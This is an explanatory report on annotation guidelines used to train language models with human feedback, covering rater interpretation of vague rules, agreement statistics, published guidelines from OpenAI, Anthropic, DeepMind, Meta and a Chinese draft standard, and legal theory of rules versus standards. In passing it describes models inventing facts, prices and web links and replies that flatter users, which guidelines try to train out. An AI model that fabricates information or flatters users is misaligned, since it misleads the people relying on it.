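# Annotation guidelines as specifications: how raters interpret ambiguous rules

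## How annotation guidelines shape a language model

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that people follow when they judge or write text for training a language model. A developer first trains the model to predict the next words in a huge body of existing text. This makes the model fluent, but it will also reproduce the harmful and useless parts of that text. The developer therefore pays people to compare the model's replies and uses their comparisons to correct it. This report calls these people raters, though they are also known as annotators, labellers, evaluators or contractors. It calls a language model that does the same job an AI judge.

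The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

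In RLHF, the guideline is used only in the first step, when raters consult it to choose between responses. The language model never receives the guideline's text and is influenced by it only through those choices. Whatever its title, a guideline serves as a specification (a document that states how a model should behave) once the labels raters produce with it are used to train a model. But training rewards the model for following the guideline as raters understood it.

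### One instruction, from draft to model

A policy or research team at the developer usually writes instructions such as "prefer the less harmful reply". For InstructGPT, an early and influential OpenAI model, the researchers wrote the labelling instructions themselves. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they say openly that they were "aligning to our preferences".

Raters often work for a firm other than the model's developer. Two of the contractors who spoke to the reporter Joseph Cox about their work on OpenAI's models were hired through Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, also cites an internal document as evidence that such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. A vendor that trains this many people adds its own text to the guidelines. For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how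 native-like language models sound in 47 languages, the vendor supplemented the researchers' guideline with a walkthrough video, clarification documents and practice quizzes. A rater may therefore first read a term like "less harmful" in a vendor's paraphrase.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study on labelling disease names, concludes that if raters need this kind of training to read a guideline as intended, the guideline is deficient and its authors should add the missing knowledge. That seems a little harsh, since some of what people gain in training is practice. Many raters also report getting too little training. In the survey for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% of 160 data workers in the United States said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union campaigns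 on behalf of these workers, so the figure is better evidence that the complaint exists than of how common it is across the industry.

Raters usually take a test before they start work. It is graded against gold labels, which are answers fixed in advance by the guideline's writers or experts they trust. *MENLO* set the pass mark at 80% and retrained those who scored lower. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Gold labels may also teach raters rules that are missing from the guideline. If a blunt reply about a medical symptom is labeled more harmful than a soothing one, candidates learn that the writers count causing alarm as harm, even though the guideline doesn't include this rule.

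An answer key can also hide ambiguity in the items. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for each, because the next stage of the project required one. On such an item, the test measures how well a candidate guesses the label the key's author chose. As a precaution, Thomson (2026) recommends that experts creating gold labels work independently before they discuss anything, so that the labels show differences in interpretation before discussion removes them.

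Raters still encounter hard cases after the test. The InstructGPT researchers used a shared chat room to answer questions about edge cases, and the contractors in Cox's report ask one another for advice in Slack channels. If a supervisor answers in one of these chats that an insult counts as harmful even when the user asked for it, the guideline changes only for the raters who read the message.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, uses internal documents to describe an OpenAI project in which raters read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Raters are therefore already interpreting when they write the summary, before they consider harm. A rater told only to "prefer the less harmful reply" does not know whether to judge harm by the company's policy, their own view or the standards of the community. Coyne calls the result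 fragmentation, a set of labels in which different raters answered different questions, and plausibly conjectures that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

The reward model learns from records of which reply raters preferred. If most raters treated blunt medical advice as harmful, the reward model will score bluntness lower and the finished model will discuss symptoms more gently, even if the developer never wrote a rule about medicine.

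### Four ways a text can leave a case open

Raters can follow "prefer the less harmful reply" with care and still disagree, for reasons that call for different repairs.

Lawyers distinguish ambiguity, where a word has two meanings, from vagueness, a distinction that Solum (2010) puts first in an essay on legal interpretation. A "harmful reply" can mean one that hurts the person reading it, such as an insult, or one that helps the reader hurt somebody else, such as working instructions for a weapon. Unless the guidelines define the term, two conscientious raters comparing a rude refusal with a polite set of weapon instructions can make opposite choices, each correct under one sense.

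A word can still be vague after it has been defined. Suppose the guidelines define "harmful" as "equips the reader to hurt somebody". An explanation of which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed will protect most readers and equip a few to hurt somebody. The definition doesn't settle how much the reply must help those few before it counts as harmful. There are clear cases at either end but no line between them. *Vagueness in Law* (2000) describes the same problem in courts, where vague expressions produce borderline cases in which the application of the law is indeterminate. A better dictionary definition will not narrow the range of borderline cases, but worked examples or a numerical threshold can.

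A guideline has a gap when none of its provisions decides a case. Suppose a guideline covers only harm, and a rater must choose between two equally harmless replies, one of which blatantly flatters the user. Even if the guideline is clearly worded, it gives the rater no basis for choosing. Its writers can add a provision or explicitly leave the case to the rater's judgment, as Google does in its instructions to search raters. In *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines*, Yan counted 19 places where Google asks for the rater's own judgment.

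Principles conflict when they apply to the same case but favor different replies. If the guidelines include both "prefer the more helpful reply" and "prefer the less harmful reply", a competent but dangerous answer satisfies the first and violates the second. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) finds that such conflicts are frequent among the principles that the AI company Anthropic has published for its models. Principles that are not about danger can conflict too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who complains of tiredness, where the rater should value accuracy, referral to experts and the patient's peace of mind. The preferred reply depends on how the rater ranks these three aims. An explicit ranking would decide such cases, but without one the rater has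 discretion to choose the label.

Research on AI tends to use "ambiguity" for vague rules, gaps and conflicts alike. Harvey and colleagues apply the word whenever the instructions give too little information to determine the label, and He and colleagues' "interpretive ambiguity" covers both vague and inconsistent rules. This broad usage works well enough for counting disagreements, but it is less useful to an author deciding what to change in the guidelines, because a definition will not fill a gap and an extra rule may create a conflict.

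The item being rated can be unclear, as well as the guideline. The distinction is clearest in work on natural language inference, a task in which raters read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) builds on earlier taxonomies to trace disagreement in this task to the guideline, the content or the rater's own habits. The guideline is at fault if it doesn't explain what to do when the second sentence is a question. Questions are neither true nor false, so raters have to turn them into statements first, and without instructions they will do so differently. In another item, the content is ambiguous. According to the first sentence, an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when its new building opens, and according to the second, it already has a waiting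 list. The first sentence supports two readings, so some raters take the hope to imply a list, while others stick to what is stated. Some raters also have a habit of marking an implication when the two sentences share many words, without weighing the meaning.

Jayaweera and Dorr argue that clearer instructions can usually fix faults in the guideline, whereas ambiguity in the content reflects real differences in how people understand language and should be recorded. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because a guideline can also determine the label for ambiguous content. Adding the line "count only what the first sentence states" would settle the label in the waiting-list case, even though the sentence would still have two possible readings. Jayaweera and Dorr also concede that no established method can yet distinguish the sources of disagreement in existing data.

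The same problem arises with harm when a user asks how to get rid of a neighbour's dog. The user may want to complain to the council or to poison the dog, and the rater cannot work out which from any definition of "harmful". Guideline writers can at most prescribe how to treat doubtful prompts, for example by assuming the innocent reading. Showing the rater the rest of the conversation is often a better fix. Harvey and colleagues use a separate term, impossibility, for items that contain too little information to label, because rewriting the instructions does not supply the missing information.

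### What agreement figures measure

Developers and researchers mostly detect these troubles by having several raters label the same items. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much commoner than the other, since two people who seldom flag anything will agree most of the time however they read the guideline. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

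κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less than they would by chance.

Suppose two raters check 100 replies for violations of a rule against harm. Each marks 20 as violations, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, both would mark a given reply with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 80%. Most of that raw agreement comes from the 70 replies both raters passed. Of the 30 replies that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 10.

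If each rater had flagged 50 replies, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so comparing two guidelines by kappa means little unless both were tried on similar material. For larger groups of raters and for incomplete data, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar but compares observed with expected disagreement.

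With a kappa of 0.375, swapping one rater for the other would change many of the labels that matter. The kappa alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be any of the four faults in the text, unclear items, poor training, haste or a real difference in values. Giving raters the same items again some weeks later can help narrow it down. Raters who repeat their earlier labels probably have a settled reading of the guideline, while those who don't may have been guessing. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

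Harvey and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as rater error, rejected the work of large numbers of people and declined to pay for it. Disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to problems with the instructions or the items. High agreement can also mislead, because raters may share a mistake. If a vendor's training video explained "harmful" as "rude", agreement would rise and the labels would get worse.

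### The comparison with law

The legal system offers a much older model for writing general instructions that others apply to particular cases. In He and colleagues' comparison, writing the principles resembles legislation, applying them to a given output resembles adjudication, and training the model on the results resembles enforcement. They were describing Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judge applies written principles, but the comparison fits human raters at least as well. It is useful mainly because it draws attention to adjudication. He and colleagues observe that most technical research goes into enforcement, yet training can only enforce whatever interpretation the adjudicators adopted.

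Raters differ from judges in several ways. A judge normally explains a decision, so a later court can see which reading of the statute prevailed. Buyl and colleagues point out that a rater's choice between two replies records neither the reason for it nor the weight the rater gave to competing principles. Some projects collect more than this. Raters on Project Lily, for example, write critiques. But in the standard method, the reward model learns from the rankings.

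Raters also rarely have anything like an appeal. Contractors review other contractors' work, but one internal document that Cox quotes forbids reviewers to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, in case the raters learn to hide it. That instruction concerns cheating rather than the meaning of a guideline, but it still denies raters a reasoned ruling they could contest. Coyne argues that when the purpose of labelling is to extend the developer's own preferences, the developer has no reason to hold back from overruling a label it thinks wrong, so it both writes the rules and has the final say on how they apply.

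These absences are more serious at scale. Courts decide comparatively few cases, each with visible stakes, and a doubtful precedent spreads slowly enough for other judges to criticise or limit it. Raters make a great many choices that each look trivial, and training combines them into a reading of the guidelines. As Buyl and colleagues note, once the model is deployed, it can apply that reading in millions of conversations at once.

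## What published labelling instructions tell raters

Published labelling instructions differ most in how much they leave to the rater's judgement. Some directives are rules, such as "do not claim to have a body", which a rater can apply without weighing their purpose. Others are standards, such as "do not be harmful", which the rater has to interpret case by case. Nearly every guideline contains both. Developers also differ on what raters should do when two replies seem equally good and how to check the labels.

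### OpenAI's three values and their order

OpenAI asked the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a long excerpt from the guideline. Each value is a standard, with a one-sentence definition and a list of examples. A helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not assuming that "football" is the American game. A truthful output corrects false premises, so a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail should learn that she didn't. Harm covers physical, psychological and social injury to people, and damage to property, the environment and institutions. A few of the examples come close to rules. Under one, sexual or violent content counts against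 an output only if the user did not ask for it, so a murder scene written at a novelist's request would not be marked down for violence.

The excerpt is most precise about trade-offs. Raters should normally rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one, unless the latter is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes domain such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. When two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should prefer the one less likely to harm an end user, or record a tie if that is unclear. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

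To apply the exception, raters have to judge what counts as "much more" and "slightly less". Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One reply gives a full method with the wrong soaking time, and the other is accurate but only suggests using a stain remover. Two raters can follow the exception and still rank the replies in opposite orders, because one considers a wrong soaking time a slight fault and the other doesn't.

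The published excerpt comes from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. When raters labelled the training data, they put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that reversing that order in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, and that the acceptable risk varies between applications. Anyone who reads the excerpt as InstructGPT's specification will expect a more cautious model than the one OpenAI trained.

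OpenAI also dropped an early standard, whether an output was "potentially harmful", because it required raters to speculate too much about how somebody might use the output. The researchers replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. Most of these are easier to answer, but one of them, whether an output is inappropriate for a customer assistant, leaves nearly as much to raters' judgment as the original question.

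A shorter guideline on toxic language, which Ouyang and colleagues print in full, contains a small drafting error. Raters had to score how plausibly each output continued a given text. The introduction gives a scale from 0 to 2, but the definitions run from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7. Under a later tie-break, raters should prioritise low toxicity when both outputs are plausible, defined there as a score of 2. On the seven-point scale, a 2 would mean the output is barely plausible. Most raters probably guessed the intended meaning, but they had to ignore the literal wording to do so.

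Most of OpenAI's checks measured agreement with its researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and reported which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The raters who passed the screening agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77%, so the test does not seem to have made raters' readings more uniform. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

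### Anthropic's appeal to intuition

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described a looser approach at Anthropic. The researchers thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, so they largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Workers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

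For the first task, Anthropic gave workers a page of detailed instructions with worked examples. If a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the model answers "$317", workers should never reward it, because the model cannot look up prices. If a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, the model should not cite made-up statistics or claim to have a son who is good with animals. The model should also stay polite and refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate. The flight and dog examples amount to a rule never to reward invented facts, which settles many comparisons that the word "helpful" alone leaves open.

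Partway through the project, the researchers sent a Slack message to their roughly 30 most regular workers. It suggested, among other things, asking the model for vital information and treating factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. By that standard, a friendly reply that gives the wrong emergency number is harmful. The workers who mainly did the harmfulness task came from a larger pool outside this group, so "harmful" may have meant different things in different parts of the data.

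Workers who found two replies equally good or equally bad were told to choose a button near the middle of the scale. The researchers then discarded every comparison rated with the weakest preference, which removed most ties.

Anthropic staff selected workers by reading samples of their conversations and keeping the people who wrote well, on the theory that they would also judge well, rather than by measuring agreement. The researchers tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the measure would have penalised them. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the written guidance had little effect. Anthropic warned workers in the instructions to distrust any web link, since the model had no internet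 access and often made links up, yet workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) relies even more on the rater's own view. Lambert, a researcher who writes about RLHF, adapted part of OpenAI's guideline but defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The instructions don't mention harm or set an order of priority. Raters move a slider from 1 to 8, which has no midpoint, so a rater who considers the replies equal must still record a slight preference for one.

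### One rule or one value at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes 23 rules that DeepMind's researchers wrote for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. They considered umbrella terms such as "toxicity" too ambiguous, so they made each rule narrow and short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. In one of the main tasks, a rater sees a single rule, tries to get the chatbot to break it, and then reports whether it did. Several rules include an exception in brackets. For example, Sparrow must not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. A legal expert at the company helped word the rules on law, medicine and finance.

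Some of Sparrow's 23 rules are not rules in the strict sense. A rater can check whether Sparrow pretended to have a body, but needs judgement to decide whether its language "can reasonably be considered harassment". DeepMind added the harassment rule to catch replies that raters found hateful but that the narrower rules on threats, insults and attacks on identity did not cover. The researchers left out doxing, the publication of somebody's private details, because they could not see how to write a rule for it.

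Because raters see one rule at a time, they never have to weigh the rules against each other. A formula does that later. When Sparrow picks among several candidate replies, it gives each one a score:

score = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's predicted score for general preference, a is the average of such scores, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply obeys one of the n rules. The second term is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so all the rules count equally and none is absolute.

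Suppose n is 23. A reply of average appeal that certainly obeys every rule scores 0.5. A reply that almost certainly breaks one rule (r = 0.01) and obeys the rest has a second term of 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If its preference score is half a point above average, its first term is about 0.62 and the product is 0.51, so the reply that breaks a rule narrowly wins. The designers' formula therefore lets a modest gain in appeal outweigh a threat or an insult, although no rater ever decided that it should.

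In another task, raters chose the reply they thought best, which left much of the judgement of helpfulness to them. Raters began with five to ten practice items, each followed by the researchers' answer and an explanation. For both the reply task and the rating of rule violations, DeepMind kept only data from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, describes separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under the first but unsafe under the second. Raters must choose one of two replies and then state how much better it is, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure.

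Meta used these grades in training its reward models, with the loss

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

where r_c and r_r are the model's scores for the chosen and the rejected reply, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. A "significantly better" label therefore pushes the two scores further apart than a near tie does. The near ties carried little information in any case. On Meta's own safety test set, its safety reward model predicted 94% of the choices that raters had graded "significantly better", but only 55% of those in the lowest grade.

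Conflicts between the two values still arose, and Meta resolved some of them by filtering the data. During the safety task, raters also recorded which replies were safe. Meta excluded every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because the researchers believed that people would prefer the safer reply. This removed cases in which a rater had put something else above safety, so the filter works as an unstated rule that safety comes first. Meta explicitly told the people who wrote model answers to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness.

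Guidelines for testing finished models involve the same choices. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) includes instructions for marking 2,000 replies as unsafe or not. The instructions start with a standard, under which a reply is unsafe if it creates or increases a risk of harm or makes the harm more severe. They then add rules for awkward cases. A reply with one unsafe part counts as unsafe, but raters should not mark a reply unsafe just because they have doubts. Raters should also assume that the user is in North America or Western Europe, which at least narrows down whose laws and customs to consider.

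### Search raters, ChatGPT reviewers and a Chinese standard

In the edition of its search-rating guidelines that Yan described in March 2023, Google defines words as basic as "query" and "results", tells raters not to spend too long on any one rating, and explains how to choose when they hesitate between two. It also repeatedly asks them to use their own judgement. Microsoft's Bing gives its raters a decision tree for one kind of rating and a step-by-step procedure for another. Yan recommends making the questions more objective, such as asking "Is this nudity?" instead of "Is this adult content?". Raters would probably agree more often on the narrower question, though it would miss other adult content, such as an erotic story.

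OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* announced that the company intended to use its published description of desired chatbot behaviour as guidelines for the people who do its RLHF work.

The public knows the guides for Project Lily, in which contractors review ChatGPT's replies, only through Cox's report on leaked documents. According to one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". These are all standards, and the word "appropriately" leaves the rater to decide how warm a reply should be. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. A reviewer judging a reply to a user's clumsy poem therefore has to decide when warmth becomes flattery.

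Reviewers sometimes see a summary of what the user has used the chatbot for, which can help them work out what the user wants. They are supposed to escalate any task with potential safety concerns or personal information, so ordinary raters should not have to judge some of the hardest cases.

Chinese authorities have gone further and set standards for the guidelines themselves. The country's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards body (SAC) issued a draft national standard in April 2024 and a final version a year later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no public copy of the final version when it translated the draft in October 2025. The draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), requires companies to write separate labelling rules for ordinary tasks and for safety, with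 examples of risky content and methods for spotting and correcting faulty labels. It also requires at least 30% of fine-tuning entries to concern safety.

An appendix lists the risks. Many, such as discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to raters anywhere. The first category, however, is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes incitement to subvert state power and anything that harms the image of the state. The rule about the state's image is so broad that a rater cannot tell from it whether an accurate account of a corruption scandal is allowed.

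The draft also includes worked examples. When a user asks how to run a red light safely, the good reply explains that doing so is illegal and dangerous, while the bad one advises avoiding the cameras. When a user planning a trip asks about Beijing, the good reply is several paragraphs of praise for the city, while the bad one is two sentences long. Raters may wrongly conclude from the Beijing example that longer and more flattering replies are better, even though the draft elsewhere lists verbosity as a flaw.

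SAMR and SAC have the strictest rules for checking. For each task, different people must act as annotator, reviewer, arbitrator and supervisor. At least one reviewer approves each safety entry, and an arbitrator settles disagreements and records the decisions. If more than 5% of the safety entries break the rules, the company must discard the entire batch. That gives raters a strong reason to choose whichever label they expect a reviewer to accept.

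### Whose judgement the rater supplies

A rater can know a guideline thoroughly and still be unsure whose judgement to give. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and should answer as the designers would. In the second, evidence, raters supply information the designers lack, either about facts, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, raters settle the matter. Their choice gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, much as a legislature's vote does, even if the developer thinks the choice is mistaken.

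Coyne argues that each role calls for its own way of selecting raters, wording the question, checking the labels and combining them:

| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Gold labels and agreement between raters | Usually one label per item |
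| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A fair procedure, which needs its own moral argument |

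Voting shows why one procedure cannot serve every role. If three raters each have an independent 70% chance of judging a factual claim correctly, their majority will be right 78% of the time, and adding more such raters improves the odds further. Disagreement in this case is error, and voting removes some of it. But suppose seven of ten people in a community find a joke harmless and three find it offensive. A developer who wants to know what the community thinks needs that split, and a majority vote would discard the minority view. Gold labels cause a similar problem, because a developer who rejects every rater with a different view learns little about what other people think.

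Coyne thinks the choice of role should depend on the question. Extension is acceptable for tone, since no tone is objectively correct and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Questions about dosages require evidence about facts, and questions about offensive language require evidence about the community. Authority is needed to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the election has a factual answer, but thinks that refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

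OpenAI took a small step in this direction with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post that followed complaints of political bias in ChatGPT. The post set out plans to get more public input into the company's decisions. Such input counts as authority in Coyne's sense only if the company also treats the result as binding.

Coyne argues that raters can have authority even though they answer to the developer, because organisations can create roles with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. But Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no such authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent. The raters in the published projects were neither random nor representative. OpenAI's were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, hired through two vendors, and DeepMind's were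 native English speakers in Britain with university degrees. Lambert's request for whatever the rater personally finds more useful would suit a representative sample of users, but that wording doesn't make a group of contractors representative.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and both Anthropic's crowdwork and Sparrow as evidence. Coyne's reason for the Sparrow classification is that asking whether a reply broke a rule treats the answer as an objective matter. The classification seems doubtful, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, trained raters on their own answers and discarded the data of people who failed their checks, all of which point to extension. Sparrow may fit both roles, since Coyne allows that they don't compete when designers want raters to track a fact, such as whether a reply contains legal advice.

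Meta's filtering is a clearer case of extension, since the researchers were confident about what people would prefer and dropped the choices that contradicted that expectation. The Chinese draft also fits, except that the views to be extended are the state's, and the company only passes them on.

### When a guideline mixes the roles

Raters' judgments can serve as both evidence and authority, just as a jury's verdict carries weight both because jurors are likely to find the truth and because the court chose them at random. But raters cannot be both an authority and an extension of the developer, because a developer that screens and trains them until they agree with it removes the independence their authority would depend on.

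Coyne describes three failures that follow from bad mixtures. The first is self-defeat, in which parts of the process work against each other. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked, but it tended to reject candidates who disagreed with those researchers. Anthropic wanted the workers' own judgement but then discussed hard cases with them on Slack, though Coyne concedes this may have been necessary in practice.

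Coyne attributes fragmentation, where raters answer different questions, to instructions that don't specify the rater's role. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. The rest of OpenAI's instructions are a better example, because the role keeps changing. Raters have to predict a fact when they decide which output is more likely to harm an end user, but they consult personal preference when they decide which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. The toxicity guideline assigns a score of 1 to text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so raters have to judge how the community would see it. Candidates had also already learned from the hiring process that OpenAI valued agreement with its researchers.

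Four raters might judge an output containing a crude joke differently. One thinks about injury and lets it pass, while another thinks about personal taste and marks it down. A third imagines an easily offended reader, and a fourth tries to recall what the researchers flagged in the test. The reward model then learns from these labels as if all four raters had answered the same question. A majority vote would not help much, because the raters would still be answering different questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI saved money by having a single contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no vote and the result depended on which contractor received the item.

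Nobody yet knows how much disagreement arises because raters settle on different questions. InstructGPT's figures fit this explanation, since such raters could all find the instructions clear and still disagree, but they equally fit raters who shared a question and found the items hard. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of prompts about critical safety risks, the researchers explicitly told three trained raters to apply the guideline and not their own beliefs. All three gave the same label to 92% of 3,000 replies. Stating the raters' role can explain only part of this agreement, because the question was yes-or-no and the researchers had already revised the guideline over several rounds to resolve edge cases. A fairer test would give two groups the same items and guideline, and tell only one group whose judgement to use.

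Coyne worries most about misattribution, in which a developer gives raters a different role from the one it publicly describes. A company might claim to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping the final say, and so appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs. Anthropic's statement that it mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit fits poorly with its page of worked examples and its Slack message about inaccuracy. But the researchers printed excerpts from both in the same paper, so readers can judge.

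Coyne proposes dividing the labelling by subject and giving each part the role that suits it, with separate raters, questions and checks for tone, facts and offensiveness. Meta takes a modest step in this direction by separating helpfulness from safety. Somebody must still decide how much each part counts when the parts conflict, and Coyne suggests asking whether that decision also calls for extension, evidence or authority. Sparrow's designers made the decision themselves when they chose a geometric mean.

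## Precise rules or broad standards

DeepMind wrote narrow rules for Sparrow, while Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. Lawyers have argued about the same choice for decades, and most of their arguments also apply to raters. To stop a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines, a developer might write a rule, such as "Do not state a dosage", or a standard, such as "Do not give advice a careful pharmacist would withhold".

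Suppose a user has taken several paracetamol tablets since the morning, has thrown away the packet and asks how many an adult can safely take in a day. A pharmacist would give the figure, because a user who doesn't know it may take too many. A rater applying the rule has to mark that reply down, so the rule is over-inclusive. Another user takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and a careful pharmacist would advise against the combination. But the reply "Yes, that's fine" passes because it contains no dosage, so the rule is also under-inclusive.

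Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, finds the same misfit in the age at which people can make binding contracts. The age limit is meant to protect people who are too immature to bargain. A court could assess each person's maturity, but anybody can check whether someone is 21. A fixed age of 21 protects some shrewd twenty-year-olds who don't need it and fails to protect some naive adults who do. But it leaves judges less room for prejudice, and people can tell before they sign whether they are old enough to be bound.

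Kennedy also separates how easy a directive is to check from how many cases it covers. "Do not state any figure about health" is as easy to check as the dosage rule, but it would also prohibit a reply that gives normal body temperature. A developer who finds the dosage rule too broad can therefore narrow it, perhaps to prescription drugs, without switching to a standard. Raters would then have to know which drugs need a prescription, and that varies between countries.

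### Three tests of precision

Telling guideline writers to be more precise doesn't help much unless they know which kind of precision is missing. In a 1983 article on how government agencies word their rules, the legal scholar Colin Diver distinguished three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort. It is congruent if applying it produces the results its writers wanted.

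Diver's example was the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Anyone can understand and apply an age limit, but some pilots of 62 are safe and some of 50 are not, so the limit is not very congruent with its purpose. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident matches the purpose exactly in principle, but two officials may disagree about what is unreasonable. A set of tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours could be both clear and fairly congruent, but officials would find it laborious to use.

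The dosage rule resembles the age limit. It is accessible and mostly transparent, although raters might disagree about whether "take half of what you took yesterday" states a dosage. Its weakness is congruence. The pharmacist standard is congruent only if the rater knows what a pharmacist knows. A rater who has never heard that warfarin and ibuprofen interact will pass the dangerous reply under either the rule or the standard. The developer could issue a long table of drugs, doses and interactions, but a rater with two minutes for each item might not open it.

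Each fault shows up differently. If raters split over "half of what you took yesterday", the guideline writers need to define "dosage". If raters are slow or ignore the table, it needs to be shorter or easier to search. Poor congruence is the hardest to notice, because raters who apply a bad rule correctly will agree with one another. The writers can find it only by checking whether the labels are the ones they wanted.

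### Paying before or after the case arises

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The people who write a rule settle what it requires before anyone acts, whereas the people who apply a standard work that out afterwards, when a case comes up. A rule therefore usually takes more effort to write, and a standard takes more effort to apply, because each person who uses it has to redo some of the writers' thinking. Rules suit situations that recur often, while standards suit those that are rare or vary a lot.

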